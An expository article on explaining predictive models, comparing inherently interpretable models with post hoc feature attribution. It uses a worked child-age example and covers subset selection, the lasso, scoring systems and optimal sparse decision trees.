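# Explaining a model by simplifying it, compared with post hoc feature attribution

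## Two ways to explain a prediction, and the error each can make

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses known facts about a new case to estimate something unknown. Banks use such models to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to judge whether a patient has a disease. Many models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, but the people affected by their predictions often want a reason. A developer can restrict the model during fitting so that a person can read the finished rule as the explanation. This produces an *inherently interpretable model*, which may predict less accurately than an unrestricted one. Alternatively, the developer can keep the complicated model and afterwards compute a score for how much each input contributed to a given prediction. These scores are called a *post hoc attribution*, and they may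 misdescribe the model.

### Estimating a child's age

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) uses an example small enough to check by hand, estimating a child's age from height and weight. Height and weight are the *features*, and age is the *target*. The paper standardises both features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a height of 0 is average and a height of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The features have a correlation of 0.9, so taller children are usually heavier.

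Fitting a model takes *training data*, cases with a known target, and a *loss*, a number that grows with the model's errors. The loss in this example is the mean squared error (MSE),

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the true age of child $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's estimate and $n$ is the number of children. Because of the squaring, one miss of 2 costs as much as four misses of 1. A low loss on the training data proves little by itself, since a flexible enough model can memorise the cases. Developers therefore hold back some cases as *test data*, and *predictive accuracy* means performance on those.

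Least squares, the method that picks the coefficients with the lowest MSE, gives

$$\text{age} = 2.12 \cdot \text{height} - 0.94 \cdot \text{weight},$$

with an MSE of 0.25. A model with both coefficients at zero gives every child the average age, and its MSE is 2.04, so the fitted model removes nearly nine tenths of the squared error. Age counts from its average, which makes 2.04 the variance of age. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, a companion paper, call the target normalised too, but a standardised target would have a variance of 1, so it is safer to read age as centred and not rescaled. The toy problem has no test data, and 0.25 measures fit to the cases in hand.

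This is the *full model* of the example, the most accurate one available with no limit on its complexity. Full models are rarely this short, but a short one lets anyone check by hand what a method does to it.

The negative coefficient for weight looks wrong, because older children weigh more, and the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.68 between weight and age. Yet of two equally tall children, the heavier one gets the lower estimate. The explanation depends on how least squares treats correlated features, so it comes later, with the mechanics of fitting linear models.

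### Restricting the model, or explaining it afterwards

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the search for an interpretable model as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f), \quad \text{subject to a constraint on } f.$$

The candidate model $f$ comes from a class $\mathcal{F}$, and each $z_i$ is a training case. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, for instance with every non-zero coefficient, and $C$ sets how much extra loss the developer will accept for a simpler model. The constraint is a hard limit, such as "at most one feature". On the age data, that limit rules out the full model, and every remaining linear model has an MSE above 0.25.

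The accuracy that a developer gives up in this way is the *price of interpretability*. Rudin and colleagues deny that interpretability generally requires this loss, because simple models often match complex ones on tabular data, which fits in a spreadsheet with a meaningful quantity in each column. Bertsimas and colleagues add a variant that presents the model to the reader as a sequence, starting from something trivial and growing one small step at a time.

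Post hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained, without changing it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write this as $g = E(h)$, where $h$ is the trained model, $E$ the explanation method and $g$ the explanation. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP return one number per feature for each prediction. Another option is a *surrogate model*, a simple model trained to imitate the outputs of the complex one. Neither post hoc methods nor methods that build interpretability into the model have a formal definition, as *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) points out. In practice, they differ in whether the work happens while the model is being built or afterwards.

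### Accuracy and fidelity

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) identifies two places where error can enter. The model may approximate the data poorly, and the explanation may approximate the model poorly. Predictive accuracy is how well the model matches the data. Murdoch and colleagues call the explanation's match to the model descriptive accuracy, while others call it faithfulness or *fidelity*. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses faithfulness to mean how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with a particular input.

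The law sometimes requires fidelity to the model. An American lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. A notice can meet that standard even if the model wrongly predicted that the applicant would default. The two properties therefore vary independently, and every combination of them can occur.

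| | Explanation matches the model | Explanation does not match the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model** | Sparse models of power failures in New York City | The full age model, with the account "at a given height, extra weight raises the estimated age" |
| **Inaccurate model** | age = −0.94 · weight | The COMPAS score, with a linear surrogate (disputed) |

Rudin, who worked on the power-failure project, describes it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The records were messy, and some cable data went back to the 1890s. With the data held fixed, the algorithms came within 1% of each other. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding faults in the data and starting again, and the most accurate predictors it found were sparse, meaning that they had few non-zero parts. This is one participant's account of one project, so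 it shows that the combination is possible but not how common it is.

Removing height from the full age model leaves the weight-only model. It is completely understandable, but its MSE is 4.74, more than twice that of predicting the average age for every child.

The false account of the full model gets the sign of the weight coefficient backwards, but it would still convince many people. For this reason, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) separates *plausibility*, how reasonable an explanation looks to a reader, from faithfulness. Anyone can catch the mistake when there are only two coefficients to look at, but a plausible and wrong account of a model with millions can go unnoticed.

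COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear surrogate for it with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while using different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a linear surrogate can use race to account for nonlinear effects of the other two. Outsiders cannot check the formula because it is secret, and Rudin claims only that COMPAS may well not use race. COMPAS's place in the "inaccurate" row is also arguable. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. That is a poor result for a score with more than 130 inputs, but it doesn't show how accurate either method is.

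An explanation can also fail by containing too little information. Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog, each marking the parts of the image that a classifier uses as evidence for a label. The map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may be right about which parts the network uses, but they don't help anyone see why the answer was a dog.

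Fidelity can also depend on which comparison one makes. In the full age model, the statement "heavier children get higher estimates" is true of heavy and light children in general, because heavy children are mostly tall and height raises the estimate, but it is false of two children of the same height. Both results follow from the same two coefficients. Shanklin and colleagues trace disagreements between published measures of fidelity to such choices, and they prove that any two of three existing measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

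### What each approach can get wrong

Post hoc attribution does not change a model's predictions. The age model's MSE stays at 0.25 regardless of the explanation, so the error attribution can add is infidelity, meaning that it misdescribes what the model computes. The terms of an inherently interpretable model are the calculation itself, so a person who reads them correctly cannot be wrong about what it computes. Such a model can still fail by predicting badly or by being too complex for its reader to understand. Murdoch and colleagues draw the same contrast, in which both approaches aim at fidelity but only restricting the model affects predictive accuracy.

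Whether a model is too much for its reader depends on the reader. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, build the audience into their definition of explainability for that reason. A linear model with 300 coefficients is formally its own explanation, and nobody could hold it in mind; Rudin cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. (An attribution with 300 scores has the same trouble, on top of any infidelity.)

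Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot have perfect fidelity. If it matched the full model everywhere, it would equal the full model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases are which. This argument seems right about a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is much less convincing against a narrow statement. For example, "With a credit history, and everything else unchanged, this applicant would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a model with thousands of terms. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Rudin co-wrote, relies on this and claims complete faithfulness for explanations of this form.

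Neither approach by itself reveals how the world works. Oh and Jin describe a chain in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the phenomenon. They argue that even if both approximations were perfect, they would yield no knowledge of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, because one check compares the model's outputs with outcomes, the other compares the explanation with the model, and neither tests the mechanism. For example, the coefficient of −0.94 is an exact fact about a well-fitting model, but it is no reason to think that gaining weight makes a child younger. Oh and Jin allow that such a chain can suggest hypotheses, if there is outside evidence to test them against.

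### Units of simplicity

We measure a model's simplicity by counting something, and what we count depends on the kind of model. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes the main families. An additive model replaces each coefficient of a linear model with a curve, or *shape function*, of one feature or sometimes two. A rule set is a collection of if-then statements. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, called splits, until each case reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds the prediction.

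| Kind of model | Size of the whole model | What a reader follows for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Non-zero coefficients | Coefficient times feature value, for each feature in use |
| Additive model | Shape functions | The height of each curve at the case's values |
| Rule set | Rules | The conditions of each rule that applies |
| Decision tree | Splits, leaves or depth | The conditions on the path to one leaf |

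The size of a neural network is usually measured by its number of non-zero weights, each of which is a number attached to one connection. Size can also be measured by the number of features a model uses, which can give a different count. A tree may split on height ten times and still use a single feature. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that LASSO, a fitting method that pushes coefficients to zero, shortens ordinary linear models, but that the number of terms rises again when the developer adds powers and products of the same features. The same benchmark warns against comparing sizes across model families, and there is no way to convert five coefficients into an equivalent number of splits. Small counts also do not suit every kind of data. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

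The table's last two columns can differ widely. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) uses the standard terms *global* interpretability, for a model's overall logic, and *local* interpretability, for its prediction in one case. Sun, Chen and colleagues measure local interpretability by counting the fewest features in a person's data that one must reset to typical values to flip the decision. If an applicant with a job and a bank account is rejected only for lacking a credit history, the count is 1, however many features the model has. On a German credit data set, they trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees and a small neural network, which used up to all 20 features. The average count was between 1.58 and 1.74.

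A sparse model does not guarantee the shortest explanation, either. On census data about income, the same researchers counted in the other direction, measuring how many of a person's values must be placed into a typical profile to produce the prediction. A logistic regression with 88% of its coefficients at zero needed 1.95 values on average. Another, which they trained specifically for short explanations, needed exactly one, although none of its coefficients were zero.

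Which of the two matters depends on who needs the explanation. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) write in *Improving Decision Sparsity* that a person subject to a decision does not care about variables that played no part in it. An engineer checking a lending model for discrimination cares about all the model's variables, and reading a thousand letters that each give an applicant one reason would be a poor substitute for reading the model.

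## Fitting a linear model with few features

A developer who wants a short linear model has to decide which features to keep and what coefficients to give them. With $p$ features there are $2^p$ sets to choose from. The age data have only four, few enough to list in full before turning to methods for larger problems.

### What dropping weight costs

Because both features are standardised, every coefficient depends on only three numbers. These are the correlation between height and weight, which is 0.9, and the covariance of each feature with age. Calculated from the published coefficients, the covariances are 1.27 for height and 0.97 for weight. In a one-feature model, the best coefficient equals the feature's covariance with age, and fitting the model reduces the MSE from its starting value of 2.04 by the square of that covariance.

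| Features kept | Height coefficient | Weight coefficient | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Height | 1.27 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Both | 2.12 | −0.94 | 0.25 |

Dropping weight raises the MSE from 0.25 to 0.42, an increase of two thirds. The change looks smaller on other scales. The typical error (the square root of the MSE) rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and the share of the variance in age that the model explains falls from 88% to 80%.

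Dropping one of two standardised features and refitting the model increases the mean squared error by $\beta_j^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\beta_j$ is the dropped feature's coefficient in the full model and $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. For weight, the increase is $0.94^2 \times 0.19 = 0.17$. If height and weight were uncorrelated, the increase would be 0.88 with the same coefficient. Height already provides most of the information that weight contributes, so a large coefficient is a poor guide to how much the error would rise without the feature.

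These figures assume that the developer refits the remaining coefficient. Deleting weight and leaving height's coefficient at 2.12 gives an MSE of 1.13. Deleting height and leaving weight's coefficient at −0.94 gives the very poor model from the previous section, with an MSE of 4.74. Refitting makes that coefficient positive and lowers the MSE to 1.10.

The change of sign also explains why weight has a negative coefficient in the full model. A child who is one standard deviation heavier than average is, on average, 0.9 standard deviations taller, and the height-only model adds $0.9 \times 1.27 = 1.15$ to the estimated age for that. Such children are in fact only 0.97 older. Least squares has to take back the difference of 0.18 through the weight coefficient. Only 19% of the variance in weight is independent of height, so it takes a coefficient of $-0.18/0.19$, or about −0.94, to do it. (Statisticians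 call a feature that works in this way a suppressor variable.)

### Best subset selection

*Best subset selection* looks for the lowest squared error that any $k$ features can achieve:

$$\min_{\beta} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - X\beta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \beta \rVert_0 \le k.$$

Here $X$ holds the features, with one row per case, $y$ holds the targets, and $\lVert\beta\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero coefficients. Trying every set of features quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight features from 100. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. For decades, the standard software was limited to about 30 features.

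Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, rewrote the problem for mixed-integer solvers, programs that optimise when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each feature gets a switch $z_j$:

$$-M z_j \le \beta_j \le M z_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_j z_j \le k.$$

The constant $M$ is larger than any coefficient in the best model. If a switch is 0, its coefficient must also be 0. At most $k$ switches may be on.

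The solver then uses *branch and bound*. It keeps the best model found so far and splits the problem by fixing one switch at a time. For each branch, it computes an optimistic bound, which is an error that no model in the branch can beat, and discards the branch if the bound is no lower than the best model's error. For example, if the solver already has the height-only model for the age data with $k = 1$, the error to beat is 0.42. Without height, all the other features together get the error no lower than 1.10, so the solver can discard the whole branch without height. Although this saves nothing when weight is the only other feature, with 100 features one such comparison would eliminate every set that lacks height.

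A good starting model speeds this up. Bertsimas and colleagues get one by repeating two steps. They move all the coefficients slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (a gradient step), then set all but the $k$ largest to zero. The procedure is fast but can get stuck. For example, when it starts from the best age model that uses only weight, the standard gradient step raises the coefficient on height from 0 to 0.21 and leaves the one on weight at 0.97. The second step then sets the height coefficient back to zero, so the procedure stays at an MSE of 1.10, and only the bounds show that a better model exists.

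Proving that a model is the best usually takes much longer than finding it. On a diabetes data set with 350 cases and 64 features, Bertsimas and colleagues found the best sets of six and seven features in seconds, but took 10 to 20 minutes to prove they were the best. With hundreds of features and thousands of cases, they found solutions and proved them optimal in minutes.

### Stepwise and stagewise selection

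*Forward stepwise selection* avoids the search. It starts with no features, adds whichever one lowers the squared error most, refits all the coefficients and repeats. If $A_{k-1}$ is the set after $k-1$ steps, and $P_S\,y$ is the least squares fit that uses the features in $S$, the next feature is

$$j_k = \arg\min_{j \notin A_{k-1}} \lVert y - P_{A_{k-1} \cup \{j\}}\, y \rVert_2^2.$$

On the age data, forward stepwise selection picks height and then weight, which agrees with best subset selection at both sizes. The two methods can disagree when features are much more useful together than alone. Suppose the target is exactly the difference between two features that have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Their correlations with the target are only 0.22 and -0.22. If a third feature is a noisy measurement of the difference and has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, forward stepwise selection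 picks it first. It never removes a feature, so it needs all three to reach the perfect fit that best subset selection finds with two.

*Stagewise selection* changes one coefficient at a time and keeps the others fixed. Bertsimas and colleagues, who build explanations from such steps, report that on the age data the MSE is 0.42 after the first step and 0.39 after the second. The best the second step can do is set the weight coefficient to −0.18, because the height coefficient stays at 1.27. Later updates alternate between the two coefficients, and each removes 19% of the remaining gap to the full model's MSE of 0.25. It therefore takes 15 updates in all to come within 0.01 of the full model, whereas two would be enough if the features were uncorrelated.

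### The lasso

The *lasso*, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the count of coefficients with the sum of their absolute values:

$$\min_{\beta} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MSE}(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

This problem is convex, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot end in a false minimum. A common algorithm cycles through the features. For feature $j$ it computes $r_j$, the covariance between the feature and whatever the other features leave unexplained, and then sets

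$$\beta_j \leftarrow \text{sign}(r_j)\,\max(|r_j| - \lambda,\, 0).$$

A feature with a covariance below $\lambda$ gets a coefficient of exactly zero, and every other coefficient is closer to zero than its least-squares value, an effect called *shrinkage*.

On the age data, height enters once $\lambda$ falls below 1.27, with a coefficient of $1.27 - \lambda$. For weight, $r$ is 0.97 minus 0.9 times the height coefficient. It starts out positive but always below $\lambda$, and it falls through zero as the height coefficient grows. At $\lambda = 0.094$, when the height coefficient has reached 1.18, $r$ is negative and matches $\lambda$ in size, so weight enters with a negative sign.

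| $\lambda$ | Height coefficient | Weight coefficient | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 or more | 0 | 0 | 2.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.094 | 1.18 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 1.62 | −0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 2.12 | −0.94 | 0.25 |

For most of this range, the lasso selects the same single feature as best subset selection but gives it too small a coefficient. Once the model includes both features, each coefficient changes by 0.1 for every 0.01 change in $\lambda$, ten times as fast as height's coefficient changed when height was the only feature. This happens because raising one coefficient while lowering the other barely changes the predictions.

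Shrinkage affects how many features the lasso keeps. Bertsimas and colleagues object that with noisy data and correlated features it needs many non-zero coefficients to predict well, some of them on features that are pure noise, and that a larger penalty then drops features that matter. A partial remedy is the *relaxed lasso*, which uses the lasso to choose the features and then moves their coefficients part or all of the way back to the least squares values. At $\lambda = 0.094$ on the age data, it can restore height from 1.18 to 1.27. (The attribution method LIME also uses a lasso to choose features, for a different purpose.)

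### Which method predicts best

The 2015 paper reported that best subset selection beat the lasso and forward stepwise selection in its simulations. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, reran the comparison over a wider range of noise levels. They generated data from linear models with 10, 100 or 1,000 features, and set the correlation between neighbouring features at 0, 0.35 or 0.7. In most of the models, only five or ten features affected the response. They chose each method's $k$ or $\lambda$ on a separate validation set.

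The results depended mainly on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the variance of the true signal divided by the variance of the noise. The lasso predicted better than best subset selection at low ratios and worse at high ones. In one set of runs with a correlation of 0.35 between features, the crossover came at a ratio of about 1.2 with 100 cases and 10 features, and at about 0.4 with 500 cases and 100 features. Stronger correlation usually raised the crossover ratio. With 1,000 features and at most 100 cases, best subset selection often did not overtake the lasso at any ratio tested.

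| Method | Time for all model sizes or penalties tried (500 cases, 100 features) | High noise | Low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset | About 2 hours, with a limit of 3 minutes per size | Less accurate | Accurate, few features |
| Forward stepwise | 0.8 seconds | Less accurate | Accurate, few features |
| Lasso | 0.01 seconds | Accurate | Less accurate, many features |
| Relaxed lasso | 0.01 seconds | Accurate | Accurate, few features |

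Best subset selection does badly on noisy data because searching through many sets of features fits some of the noise. The best five of 30 features are chosen partly because they happen to match that noise, so the model overfits as if it had more than five free coefficients. Shrinking the coefficients offsets much of this overfitting. When there is little noise, there is little overfitting to offset, and shrinkage just makes the coefficients less accurate.

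Hastie and colleagues think the original simulations, with signal-to-noise ratios from about 2 to 10, were cleaner than most real data. At a ratio of 1, a perfect model explains half the variance, which they call rare for noisy observational data, and 20% may be more typical. The age example has a ratio of about 7, higher than any they tried, so it makes unshrunk coefficients look safer than they usually are. Hastie and colleagues also attribute forward stepwise's poor results in the 2015 paper to the fact that $k$ was chosen there without validation data.

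The time limit may have put best subset selection at a disadvantage. With 100 features, the solver certified its solution as optimal for about 18 of 50 subset sizes, and with 1,000 features, for fewer than two. The published version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2020), is somewhat more favorable to the method. It finds an advantage over the lasso only at *very* high signal-to-noise ratios, but reports that best subset selection sometimes beats forward stepwise there. The relaxed lasso still performs best overall.

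For a developer who wants a short model and has no special constraints, the relaxed lasso is therefore the sensible default, and forward stepwise is a good check on it. The plain lasso suits noisy problems where accuracy matters more than a short model. Best subset selection is worth the extra computation when the limit on $k$ is strict, the data are fairly clean, or the coefficients must satisfy other rules that a mixed-integer solver can enforce. In the simulations all four methods explained similar shares of the variance, so a developer who picks the wrong one may lose little accuracy, although the number of features can differ much more.

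### What newer solvers have changed

The three-minute limit now matters much less. Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, report that general commercial solvers can handle about 1,000 cases and 1,000 features, while specialised programs can handle about 100,000 features. Their program runs many branches at once on a graphics processor. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, do the same for a wider family of models. On a problem with 16,000 cases, 16,000 features and strong correlation, they certified the best ten-feature linear model in 31 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi had not improved its bound on the same problem after three hours.

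A problem with fewer features can take longer to solve. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the same program took 101 seconds with 16,000 features and 72 minutes with 500. The smaller problem also had only 500 cases, which probably left many more sets of features nearly tied. The program had to examine 3.8 million branches to separate them.

Both programs also add a *ridge* penalty, $\lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2$, which shrinks the coefficients without setting any to zero. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this reduces overfitting when noise is high. Shrinkage is also the lasso's main advantage, and the modern form of best subset selection now shares it. Certifying the best subset faster would not have reduced overfitting by itself, because the exact best subset for a noisy sample still partly reflects that sample's noise.

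### Choosing k

The error on the training data cannot settle how many features to keep, because it falls with each one added. Bersimas and colleagues used the lasso to pick features for predicting daily trips in a bike-sharing system, and the MSE went from 0.289 with one feature to 0.146 with two and 0.107 with seven. *Cross-validation* estimates the error on new cases instead:

1. Split the training cases at random into ten equal parts.
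2. Set one part aside. For each $k$, choose the features and fit the coefficients on the other nine.
3. Measure the error of each model on the part set aside.
4. Do the same for the other nine parts, and average the ten errors for each $k$.
5. Take the $k$ with the lowest average, and fit that size of model once more on all the training cases.

The developer has to choose the features again each time step 2 is repeated. Choosing them beforehand on all the cases uses the part set aside, which makes the estimated error too low. The procedure for the lasso is the same, with values of $\lambda$ in place of $k$. The repetition makes slow methods very slow. At three minutes per fit, ten-fold cross-validation over sizes 0 to 50 takes about 25 hours.

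On the age data, cross-validation would almost certainly select both features. If the variables follow a normal distribution, a model fitted to only ten children has an expected MSE on new children of about 0.47 with height alone and 0.32 with both. But cross-validation measures only predictive accuracy, not how short the model is. Many analysts therefore use the smallest $k$ whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest. This can mean a slightly higher measured error, but the difference may only be noise.

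### When the data change, the features change

The chosen features can depend on which cases happened to be in the sample. Height is a stable choice in the age data because its correlation with age is 0.89, compared with 0.68 for weight. But suppose the data had arm span instead of weight, with a correlation of 0.9 between arm span and height, and the two features' covariances with age were 1.27 and 1.26. Adding a few children could easily change which covariance is larger, and therefore which feature is chosen.

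| Method | Height and arm span, before the swap | Height and arm span, after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Best subset, $k = 1$ | 1.27 and 0 | 0 and 1.27 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.45 |

Best subset selection replaces one model with another that shares no features with it. The lasso spreads the effect over both features and its model hardly changes, but it uses an extra feature and underestimates the total effect. In general, as Hastie and colleagues explain, the lasso's fitted values change continuously with the targets, while those of best subset and forward stepwise selection jump whenever the selected set of features changes.

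The jump barely affects accuracy, because the two models fit almost equally well. But it can mislead a reader, who may falsely conclude that arm span has nothing to do with age when it was left out only because of chance in the sample.

A developer can test for this with the *bootstrap*, by drawing a new sample of the same size from the training cases, with replacement, rerunning the whole selection, and repeating this a few hundred times. A feature that appears in 95% of the runs deserves more confidence than one that appears in 40% and alternates with a closely related feature. Liu and Lodi's program allows a more direct check. It can list every set of at most $k$ features whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best, provided it discards a branch only when the branch's bound is worse than the best loss by more than that margin. The full collection of near-best models is called the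 *Rashomon set*. If many sets are nearly tied, that is a reason not to read much into the best one.

### Scoring systems

Even a model with five features is awkward to use by hand if its coefficients are numbers like 2.12 and −0.94. A *scoring system* has small whole numbers as coefficients, so a person can add up the points. The card below is an invented example that estimates the risk that a borrower will default.

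| Statement about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +3 |
| Loan is more than half of yearly income | +2 |
| Has no savings account | +1 |
| Has held the same job for over two years | −2 |

| Total | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 1% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% |

The risks come from the logistic formula $1/(1 + e^{-(\text{total} - 3)})$. An applicant with a large loan, no savings and a steady job has a total of 1 and a risk of 12%. Without the steady job, the total would be 3 and the risk 50%.

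The older way to make such a card is to fit an ordinary regression, then scale and round its coefficients. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the Framingham-style risk scores in medicine as an example. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) warns that turning coefficients into points loses information and accuracy. Sometimes the loss is small. Rounding the age model to $2 \cdot \text{height} - \text{weight}$ raises the MSE only from 0.25 to 0.28. But if the coefficients had been 1.45 and 0.45, with the same correlation of 0.9, they would have rounded down to 1 and 0. The two errors would have reinforced each other and raised the MSE by 0.77. Using 2 and 0 instead, which also keeps only the first feature, would have raised it by only 0.06.

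Finding such combinations requires choosing all the whole numbers together. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, do this with a method they call SLIM:

$$\min_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{case } i \text{ misclassified}] + C\lVert\beta\rVert_0, \qquad \beta_j \in \{-10, \dots, 10\}.$$

The method counts mistakes directly, adds a penalty of $C$ for each feature used, and restricts coefficients to the listed values. The developer chooses the range. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) gives −5 to 5 and −10 to 10 as typical ranges, and shows how to force a coefficient to be non-negative when the direction of an effect is known.

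SLIM predicts yes or no. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes its successor, RiskSLIM, which replaces the count of mistakes with the logistic loss. This loss penalises confident wrong probabilities, so RiskSLIM yields a table of risks like the one above. Both methods rely on mixed-integer solvers and can be slow. FasterRisk is faster but doesn't guarantee finding the best card. It produces many good cards with different features for the developer to choose from.

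*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) argues strongly for exact optimisation, claiming that approximations such as the lasso penalty hinder both accuracy and sparsity and that many data sets no longer need them. The simulations by Hastie and colleagues are evidence against the accuracy claim when data are noisy, although they tested regression, not classification. A card with few features and a narrow range of points has some protection against noise because it has fewer ways to fit it.

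A scorecard with whole-number points can still be unstable. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* notes that when regression coefficients vary with the sample, correlated features or missing data, the points and cut-offs derived from them vary too, so two hospitals can follow the same procedure and get different scorecards.

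## Fitting small trees, rule sets and additive models

A linear model gives each feature one coefficient, so it cannot represent an effect that levels off or one that depends on another feature. Suppose a railway wants to predict which commuter trains will be crowded, and has records of 400 trains, 100 for each combination of time and direction. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Into the city | Out of the city |
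|---|---|---|
| **Morning** | 90 crowded | 10 crowded |
| **Evening** | 10 crowded | 90 crowded |

An additive model without pair terms scores each train by adding a function of the time to a function of the direction. Going from morning to evening must therefore change the score by the same amount in both directions. In the data, the share of crowded trains falls by 80 percentage points in one direction and rises by 80 in the other. The model fits best with no change, so it gives every train a 50% chance of being crowded. A two-level tree can split on the time and then on the direction, and it misclassifies only 10% of the trains.

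### Greedy trees

The standard way to grow a tree is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the two groups as uniform as possible. For a yes-or-no target, it measures uniformity with the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive cases in a group. It then splits each group the same way until a stopping rule applies, and usually prunes the tree afterwards. The method is *greedy* because it chooses each split without checking which later splits would become possible.

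On the train data, a first split on either time or direction leaves two groups in which half the trains are crowded, so neither split lowers the impurity. Suppose that rain raises the share of crowded trains by five points in every combination of time and direction, and dry weather lowers it by five. If half the trains ran in the rain, a first split on weather gives groups with 55% and 45% crowded. CART makes this split because it lowers the impurity slightly. If the tree can have only two levels, it ends with an error of 45%, although a two-level tree with an error of 10% exists.

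Greedy trees rarely do this badly on real data. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which the best possible trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some data sets.

### Optimal sparse trees

GOSDT, a program that Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) describe in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, searches for the tree with the lowest value of

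$$R(T) = \ell(T) + \lambda H(T),$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the tree's loss on the training data, $H(T)$ is its number of leaves and $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. If the loss is the error rate and $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

| Tree for the train data | Error | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Weather | 0.45 | 2 | 0.47 |
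| Time, then direction | 0.10 | 4 | 0.14 |
| All three features | 0.10 | 8 | 0.18 |

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, like finding the best subset of features, and GOSDT also uses bounds to avoid examining every candidate. Suppose it has already found the tree with an objective of 0.14 and is now considering trees that split first on weather and turn the dry side into a leaf. That leaf receives half the trains and misclassifies 45% of them, which adds 0.225 to the error. The penalty for having at least two leaves adds at least 0.02. The objective is therefore at least 0.245 however the rainy side is split. Since this is above 0.14, GOSDT can discard all these trees without building any of them.

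The leaf penalty allows further shortcuts. A tree with 14 leaves has a penalty of 0.14 before any errors are counted, so the search can ignore trees that large. Splitting a leaf adds at least 0.01 to the penalty, so it cannot improve the tree if the leaf misclassifies fewer than four of the 400 trains. GOSDT also saves work by identifying each subproblem by the cases in it. Asking about time and then direction leads to the same 100 trains as asking in the reverse order, so the program solves that group only once.

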